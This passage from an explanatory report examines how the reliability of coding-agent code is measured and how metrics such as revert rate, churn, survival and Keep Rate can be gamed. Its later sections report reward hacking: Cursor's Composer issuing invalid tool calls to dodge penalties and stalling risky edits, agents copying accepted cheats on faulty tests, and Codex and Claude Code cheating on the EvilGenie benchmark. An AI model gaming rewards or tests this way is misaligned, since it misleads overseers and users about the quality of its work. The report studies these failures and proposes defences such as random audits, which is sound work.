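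An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what information it receives. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then tested 35 successive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. With only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a modest improvement, but the result shows that researchers can't assume a newer release is better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues recommend that researchers report the harness version as well as the model.

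Comparisons over time are also difficult because people have had less time to find bugs in newer PRs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that merged agent PRs were less likely than human ones to contain a commit that introduced a bug, though the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter. The share of agent PRs with such commits fell over time, which the paper suggests may reflect better models, but it would probably have fallen even if the models had stayed the same.

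Many results in earlier sections describe agents from before August 2025, which their makers have since replaced or updated many times. If newer agents make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, those results understate how reliable agent code is now. But developers may have given the newer agents harder tasks, which could keep the repair rate the same or raise it.

### Matching similar changes

Researchers can narrow the comparison further by matching each agent PR with a similar human one. Barrak and colleagues did this for PRs that changed Terraform files, a common format for describing cloud infrastructure. They paired each agent PR with the human PR closest in time from the same project, preferring one of similar size. In the 2,645 pairs that configured Amazon's cloud services, 10.4% of agent PRs and 10.3% of human PRs introduced a "sustainability smell", such as an oversized server or logs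 kept indefinitely. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so a large difference is unlikely. But these smells are signs of wasteful design rather than defects, and the two PRs in a pair could still differ in difficulty.

Matching by type of task has the same weakness. Maintainers merged PRs from disclosed agents 8.4 percentage points less often than human PRs in the same project, and adjusting for the type of change didn't reduce the gap. Either the type of task has little to do with the gap, or categories such as "create" and "modify" are too broad to capture how the work differs.

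Matching by size can introduce a new bias, because the size of a change depends partly on who wrote it. If agents write 300 lines for a job that a person would do in 70, a 70-line agent PR is probably a much smaller job than a 70-line human PR, so comparing the two favours the agent. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that PR size largely explained the differences in code quality between agents. But an agent that writes unnecessarily long fixes still gives maintainers more problems per task, even if its problem rate per line is normal. Researchers can more safely match on what they know before anyone starts writing code, such as the issue's description, the part of the program involved and an estimate of the time needed.

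### The same developer with and without an agent

Comparing each developer's agent PRs with their own other PRs removes differences in skill and experience between developers. Watanabe and colleagues did this for review outcomes and found that maintainers merged 54.9% of the accepted agent PRs without revisions, compared with 58.5% of the human ones. The researchers did not follow the code after the merge.

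The largest same-developer comparison of reverts comes from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. Gupta (2026), in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, used Greptile's customer data to compare 205,774 PRs that had signs that an agent had written them with 210,600 that did not. Each developer in the sample had opened at least three PRs of each kind in April 2026.

| Files changed | Reverts per 1,000 agent PRs | Reverts per 1,000 other PRs |
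|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| 2–3 | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| 4–10 | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| More than 10 | 2.57 | 3.57 |

Gupta expected agent PRs to look noticeably worse but concluded that they don't. The figures support this for reverts made soon after merging. The post appeared on 5 May, so developers had between a few days and about five weeks to revert each PR.

They are much weaker evidence that agents write equally good code, because each developer still chose which tasks to delegate. Suppose developers revert 2 in every 1,000 routine PRs and 10 in every 1,000 risky ones, regardless of who wrote them. If 7% of agent PRs and 20% of other PRs were risky, the revert rates would be 2.56 and 3.60 per 1,000, almost exactly the figures in the last row. A modest preference for doing risky work by hand could therefore explain the agents' largest advantage.

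Gupta acknowledges this problem and suspects that the "human" PRs may contain nearly as much AI-written code as the agents' PRs. Greptile also has a commercial interest in how companies use agents and in the review of their code. The size of the sample doesn't solve any of these problems, because more PRs reduce the effect of chance but not of developers' choices.

### What a fair experiment would require

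Random assignment is the most reliable way to stop developers' choices from affecting the result. An experiment could work as follows:

1. Maintainers list issues that they would be willing to give to either an agent or a person, and estimate how long each would take.
2. A computer randomly assigns each issue, balancing the two groups within each project and type of task. The researchers record the agent's model, harness version and setup.
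3. Everyone submits work through neutral accounts, and the researchers remove signatures and standardise the descriptions. Reviewers don't know who wrote a change, and afterwards they guess, which shows whether the disguise worked.
4. The researchers follow every merged change for the same period, such as 180 days. People who don't know the author judge whether each later fix repaired a defect in the original change.
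5. The main analysis includes every assigned issue, even if nobody merged the result.

The last step matters because random assignment makes the two sets of issues comparable, but not the subsets that pass review. In the earlier example, 60 of the agents' 100 changes and 90 of the people's were merged without defects. Reporting these counts alongside the defective merges, 2 from agents and 4 from people, would show how much useful work each group completed and how many problems reached users.

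Reviewers normally know when they are looking at an agent's work and may check it differently, so a blinded experiment would show how the code compares under equal scrutiny but not under a project's usual process. Researchers could measure both by also randomly choosing which reviewers see the author's identity.

By the formula used earlier for reverts, the experiment would need about 2,500 merged changes in each group to detect a gap in verified fixes as large as the one *Who Finishes the Job?* reports. It would need more if outcomes within a project are similar. At two hours per change, the human half would take about 5,000 hours. A large company could afford this, but its developers would probably be using a newer agent by the end of the follow-up period.

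No published trial appears to have randomly assigned comparable tasks to agents and people and then followed the merged code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what happens to code after someone writes it. The study had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned other developers to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. They found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between developers who extended AI-assisted programs and those who extended the others.

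This is useful evidence about maintainability, but the first group's use of AI was based on the developers' preferences rather than random assignment. The work took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents, and nobody deployed the programs. Borg and colleagues also describe three workplace trials that randomly gave some of 4,867 developers access to GitHub Copilot. Those trials counted completed tasks and successful builds but did not measure code quality directly.

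*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) proposes a test that needs no new human work. For each pair of related benchmark tasks, an agent does the second task, building on either an agent's or a person's solution to the first. The tasks and the agent doing the second one stay the same, so a difference in success must come from the first solution. However, the human solutions are the original developers' PRs. In benchmarks built like SWE-bench, these have already passed a project's review, which gives them an advantage over an agent's unreviewed code.

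*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* shows that random assignment is practical in real projects. In that 2025 trial, developers listed real issues from their own repositories, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. The trial measured how quickly they worked, but researchers with the list of assignments could now check those repositories to see which merged changes later needed repair. The tools are out of date, and developers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to, but at least nobody chose the tasks to suit an agent.

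## What happens if these measures become targets?

Most of the developers and agents in these studies had no reason to care about their revert rates or survival curves. They would have one if companies used these measures to choose agents, rate teams, or reward models during training. According to Goodhart's law, which *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applies to coding agents, a measure stops tracking what it was designed to measure once people optimise for it.

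Amazon had this problem with a cruder measure, how much its staff used AI. An internal leaderboard ranked employees by their activity on the company's AI developer platform. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026), some employees raised their rank by giving agents unnecessary tasks, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down. Fortune (2026) mentions reports of similar behaviour at Microsoft and Meta.

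In an October memo, Amazon's engineering leaders still defended such measures, along with counts of code changes and reviews, because long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to isolate. They called the measures "deeply flawed" but said these had correlated well with the results that matter. That correlation could weaken if more engineers start working to improve the numbers.

### Who could respond to a measure

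A development team decides whether to revert a change or fix it, how to word its commit messages, and whether to keep an agent's signature. An agent's vendor sets the defaults for signatures, influences the size of the agent's PRs, and chooses which results to advertise. Training a model on these measures can also change its behaviour in ways no one intended, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

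### Rankings and training that already use history

Greptile publishes a ranking of agents that it describes as updated monthly. These figures come from the April 2026 edition of Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026):

| Author | Reverts per 1,000 merged PRs | Files edited again within seven days | Critical problems per 10,000 merged lines | Review cycles before merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.19 | 5.7% | 0.041 | 2.46 |
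| Claude | 1.80 | 8.1% | 0.078 | 2.19 |
| People | 2.72 | 10.0% | 0.099 | 2.21 |
| Cursor's background agent | 3.41 | 8.8% | 0.145 | 2.46 |
| Devin | 3.50 | 13.5% | 0.038 | 2.11 |

Codex has the fewest reverts and repeated edits, while Devin has the fewest critical problems and review cycles. Devin's vendor could truthfully advertise that Devin has the fewest critical problems without mentioning that it also has the highest revert rate.

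Cursor uses a measure close to survival to improve its product. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, calls this measure the "Keep Rate" and defines it as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor runs different versions of its harness side by side and compares their Keep Rates. It also runs benchmarks and uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether the users were satisfied.

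Cursor also trains its Composer model on live use through reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the share of agent edits that persisted rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't say whether persistence was part of the reward. If it was, the 2.28% rise shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence that the code got better.

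Other developers could do something similar. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open framework that trains an agent on whether users accept or reject its work.

### Better numbers without better code

Below, "documented" means that someone has reported the behaviour, and "possible" means that the counting rules allow it but there seems to be no published case.

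| Measure | How the number could improve while reliability doesn't | Who could do it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Remove faulty code in an ordinary commit | Team | Possible |
| Seven-day churn | Put off an edit until day 8 | Team | Possible |
| Survival | Avoid refactoring that the code needs, or add code that nobody will touch | Team or model | Possible, though a model has avoided risky edits in general |
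| Repair rate | Describe a fix as an update, or leave minor bugs alone | Team | Possible |
| Problems per PR | Split one job into many PRs | Team, vendor or model | Possible |
| Problems per line | Write more lines for the same job | Vendor or model | Possible |
| Any comparison with people | Leave out the agent's label | Team or vendor | Missing labels are documented, but not removal to improve a score |

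Replacing reverts with manual deletions is probably the easiest of these. Greptile's method, as Gupta describes it, finds reverts by the name GitHub gives a branch when somebody presses the Revert button, so it would not count a developer deleting the same lines by hand.

Replacing a small number of reverts with ordinary commits could change the ranking. Devin's rate corresponds to about 39 reverts in 11,131 merged PRs. If developers had replaced 26 of those reverts with ordinary commits, Devin's rate would have fallen to about 1.17 per 1,000 merged PRs and it would have overtaken Codex. Teams that protect their score by avoiding reverts may also leave faults in place longer, since a revert is often the quickest way to remove a fault.

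Greptile's churn measure counts an edit only if a different author makes it, on the reasonable assumption that people who return to their own work are usually continuing it. If Greptile identifies authors by GitHub account, the measure would miss a developer's repairs to Claude Code's work submitted under the developer's own name, but would count repairs to a PR submitted from Devin's own account. This could explain part of Devin's high churn, and a vendor could lower its score by having its agent work under users' names.

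An agent could improve its survival score by leaving its old code alone when that code needs restructuring. If asked to add gift cards to the bookshop, it could copy the discount code into a new function and edit the copy. All the original lines would survive, but developers would have to fix any bug in the copied code twice. The agent could also pad its work with tests that never fail or helper functions that nothing calls.

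Changing the denominator can be just as effective. If an agent submits a job with one bad change as a single PR and developers revert it, the revert rate is 100%. If the agent splits the same job into ten PRs and developers revert only the bad one, the rate is 10%. Rates per line instead reward adding lines. In Gupta's same-developer comparison, the median PR had 171 lines with an agent and 143 without. If agents needed those extra lines to do the same work with the same number of faults, their rate of faults per line would be 16% lower.

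Denominators also change without anyone gaming them. Cursor reports that its users' median PR size more than doubled during 2026. Over such a period, larger PRs alone could explain a fall in problems per line or a rise in problems per PR.

### Leaving out the label

Removing an agent's signature affects every measure that compares agents with people. Suppose an agent and a group of people each have 1,000 merged PRs, and developers revert 10 from each group. If users remove the signature from the 100 agent PRs that look riskiest, and those include 5 of the reverts, the agent's revert rate falls from 1% to 0.56%. The unsigned PRs then count as human, which raises the human rate from 1% to 1.36%. The human rate is now more than twice the agent's, although the code is the same.

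Developers have a reason to leave out AI labels even when nobody is ranking agents. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) examined 14,300 commits found by searching for AI tools and related terms. Only 29.5% explicitly credited AI, and those drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments. The share crediting AI was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot, a gap that may partly reflect the credit line Claude Code adds automatically. Because the searches relied on commit messages that mention AI, the study can't show how many developers never mention it.

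Vendors' default settings can also affect these measures. *Agent or Human?* reports that the default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in Microsoft's code editor changed in three consecutive releases. A change like this could move thousands of commits into or out of the human baseline.

Detectors can't yet replace honest labels. *AgenTag* (2026) achieved an F1 score of 0.85 using only the text of PRs, on a test with equal numbers of agent and human PRs. F1 combines precision with the share of agent PRs found. *Agent or Human?* tested detectors on individual commits with a more realistic mix, where about 6% came from agents. The best detector had a precision of only 33%, so about two in three commits it flagged as agent-written were human. Most of the signal came from long commit messages and the size of changes, both of which an agent could easily alter.

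### What Composer learned to exploit

The clearest documented cases of a coding model gaming live feedback come from Cursor. In one case, Cursor initially discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

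Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less often. A survival measure has the same weakness, because an agent that puts off risky edits has fewer lines that could later be deleted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming harder to get away with, because users who want a working program will complain. That is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but the bookshop's negative total appeared on day 18 and the loss-making discounts on day 80. A 180-day survival result would take more than 800 of Cursor's fastest update cycles. A developer who trains on history is therefore likely to use a short window, which rewards code that looks right at first.

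### Cheating can spread without training

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents can also start gaming a score without further training. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code that recognised the test's inputs and returned the expected answers. An honest agent could fail the test or report that it was faulty.

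When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

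A code repository is also a shared record of accepted work, and Vaid names it as one way cheating could spread. If a project merges a workaround that merely satisfies its tests, later agents may follow its example. The experiments are weaker evidence about revert rates or code survival, because agents could see the test they had to pass, whereas an agent working on a PR normally can't see how anyone will score its code six months later. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most cases.

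### Is history harder to fake than a benchmark?

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on leaked tasks, and an agent can do so by exploiting the tests. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* describes EvilGenie, a benchmark built to invite such exploits, on which both Codex and Claude Code explicitly cheated. EvilGenie's designers detect cheating partly with hidden tests, which an agent can't tailor its code to.

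Repository history takes more time and effort to fake than a benchmark pass rate. To fake a record of 1,000 durable changes, a vendor would need real projects to merge them and months to pass without repairs. Opening thousands of trivial PRs, such as spelling corrections, would be easier, but researchers can filter those out.

However, the people being evaluated also write much of the data in a repository's history. A benchmark's owner decides whether a solution passed, but a team decides whether a commit message contains the word "fix", whether to squash a PR, and whether to name the agent. Repository history has no simple equivalent of hidden tests, because an evaluator can keep the scoring method secret but can't recover a label that nobody recorded.

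### Using several measures that conflict

One defence is to choose measures that are hard to improve together. A team that repairs faulty changes instead of reverting them will lower its revert rate but increase its follow-up fixes. An agent that splits its work into smaller PRs will look better per PR but no better per line.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scoring tool that once rewarded agents for finding every relevant file, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning the whole repository. The tool's developer withdrew that reward the next day. An F1 score prevents this because it also penalises irrelevant files. The paper warns against averaging several measures into one score because that creates a new target.

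*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a formula for how much protection extra checks provide. If K independent checks have probabilities s₁ to s_K of catching a false claim of success, and getting caught costs at least as much as cheating gains, then:

share of claims that can be profitably false ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K)

If revert rates, churn and survival all rely on the same label to identify an agent's commits, removing that label would defeat all three. Measuring all three would then protect against a missing label no better than measuring one. By contrast, three independent checks that each catch half of false claims would leave at most 12.5% undetected.

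### Random audits

An auditor can reduce this dependence by drawing PRs at random from everything a team merged, whether or not they carry an agent's label. The auditor would read the code and its later changes to look for hidden repairs or disguised reverts. If 3% of PRs had such a problem, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. Inside a company, the auditor could also compare the labels with the agents' usage logs, though an outsider studying public repositories usually can't.

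Audits can also show when a measure is losing its value. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between a model's proxy reward and the true reward over a moving window. The correlation should be close to 1 and drifts towards 0 or below when the model games the proxy. An evaluator could track a similar correlation across many teams, using revert rates as the proxy and the defects found by auditors as the best available substitute for the true reward. A falling correlation would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove gaming, because it could also fall if the teams' revert rates became more alike.

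### Incidents and change fail rate

Production incidents and users' bug reports come partly from people who gain nothing from a good score. The best-known measure of this kind comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines two ratios, where a deployment means releasing a new version into use:

change fail rate = deployments that need immediate intervention / all deployments

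deployment rework rate = unplanned deployments caused by a production incident / all deployments

At the bookshop, the negative total would count as a failed change if the shop had to fix it urgently, but the gift-card edit would not. Change fail rate therefore excludes much of the ordinary development that makes churn and survival hard to interpret. Like repair rates, it misses faults that nobody has triggered.

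It also doesn't require identifying the code's author, so a team gains nothing by removing an agent's signature. For the same reason, it can't be used to compare agents with people. A single deployment may include five PRs by different authors, and tracing an incident to one of them brings back the problems of attribution.

Teams can still manipulate the change fail rate. If the bookshop makes 40 deployments a month and 2 fail, its rate is 5%. If it splits the same work into 80 deployments and 2 still fail, the rate drops to 2.5%. DORA recommends smaller changes because they are easier to recover from, so a lower rate may also reflect a real improvement. Reporting the number of incidents and how long users were affected would help distinguish manipulation from real improvement. Somebody outside the team should also decide what counts as an incident.

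DORA's surveys suggest that this kind of measure can detect problems associated with AI. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that the 2024 DORA report linked a 25-point rise in AI adoption with 7.2% lower delivery stability, and that the 2025 report again found greater instability. These are correlations, and AI adoption covers much more than coding agents. But Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* recommends watching the rework rate in particular as an early warning of unchecked AI-assisted development.

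### Fixing the rules in advance

Evaluators can't choose whichever rules favour a particular agent if they publish the rules beforehand, including the definition of a revert, the observation period, the treatment of unlabelled code and the minimum sample. Definitions do sometimes change for good reasons. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA redefined its recovery measure in 2023 to exclude failures such as data-centre outages, and added the rework rate in 2024. When a definition changes, the evaluator should recalculate the old results or start a new series.

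Publishing the rules also makes them easier to game. If churn is counted for seven days, a team that knows this can wait until the eighth to rewrite its code. An evaluator could publish the method but draw the length of the churn period at random after the code is merged, and keep the choice of PRs to audit secret until then.

Lowering the stakes would help most. Harvey warns against turning DORA's measures into goals, using them to compete, or comparing very different applications. Finster argues in *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics* that focusing on them in isolation can lead teams to deploy hastily at the expense of quality. Thoughtworks recommends that teams use them to reflect on their own work. That suits a team checking whether its agent is causing extra repairs, but a company choosing between agents needs a comparison. If many companies rely on the same comparison, vendors will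 have a reason to optimise for it.
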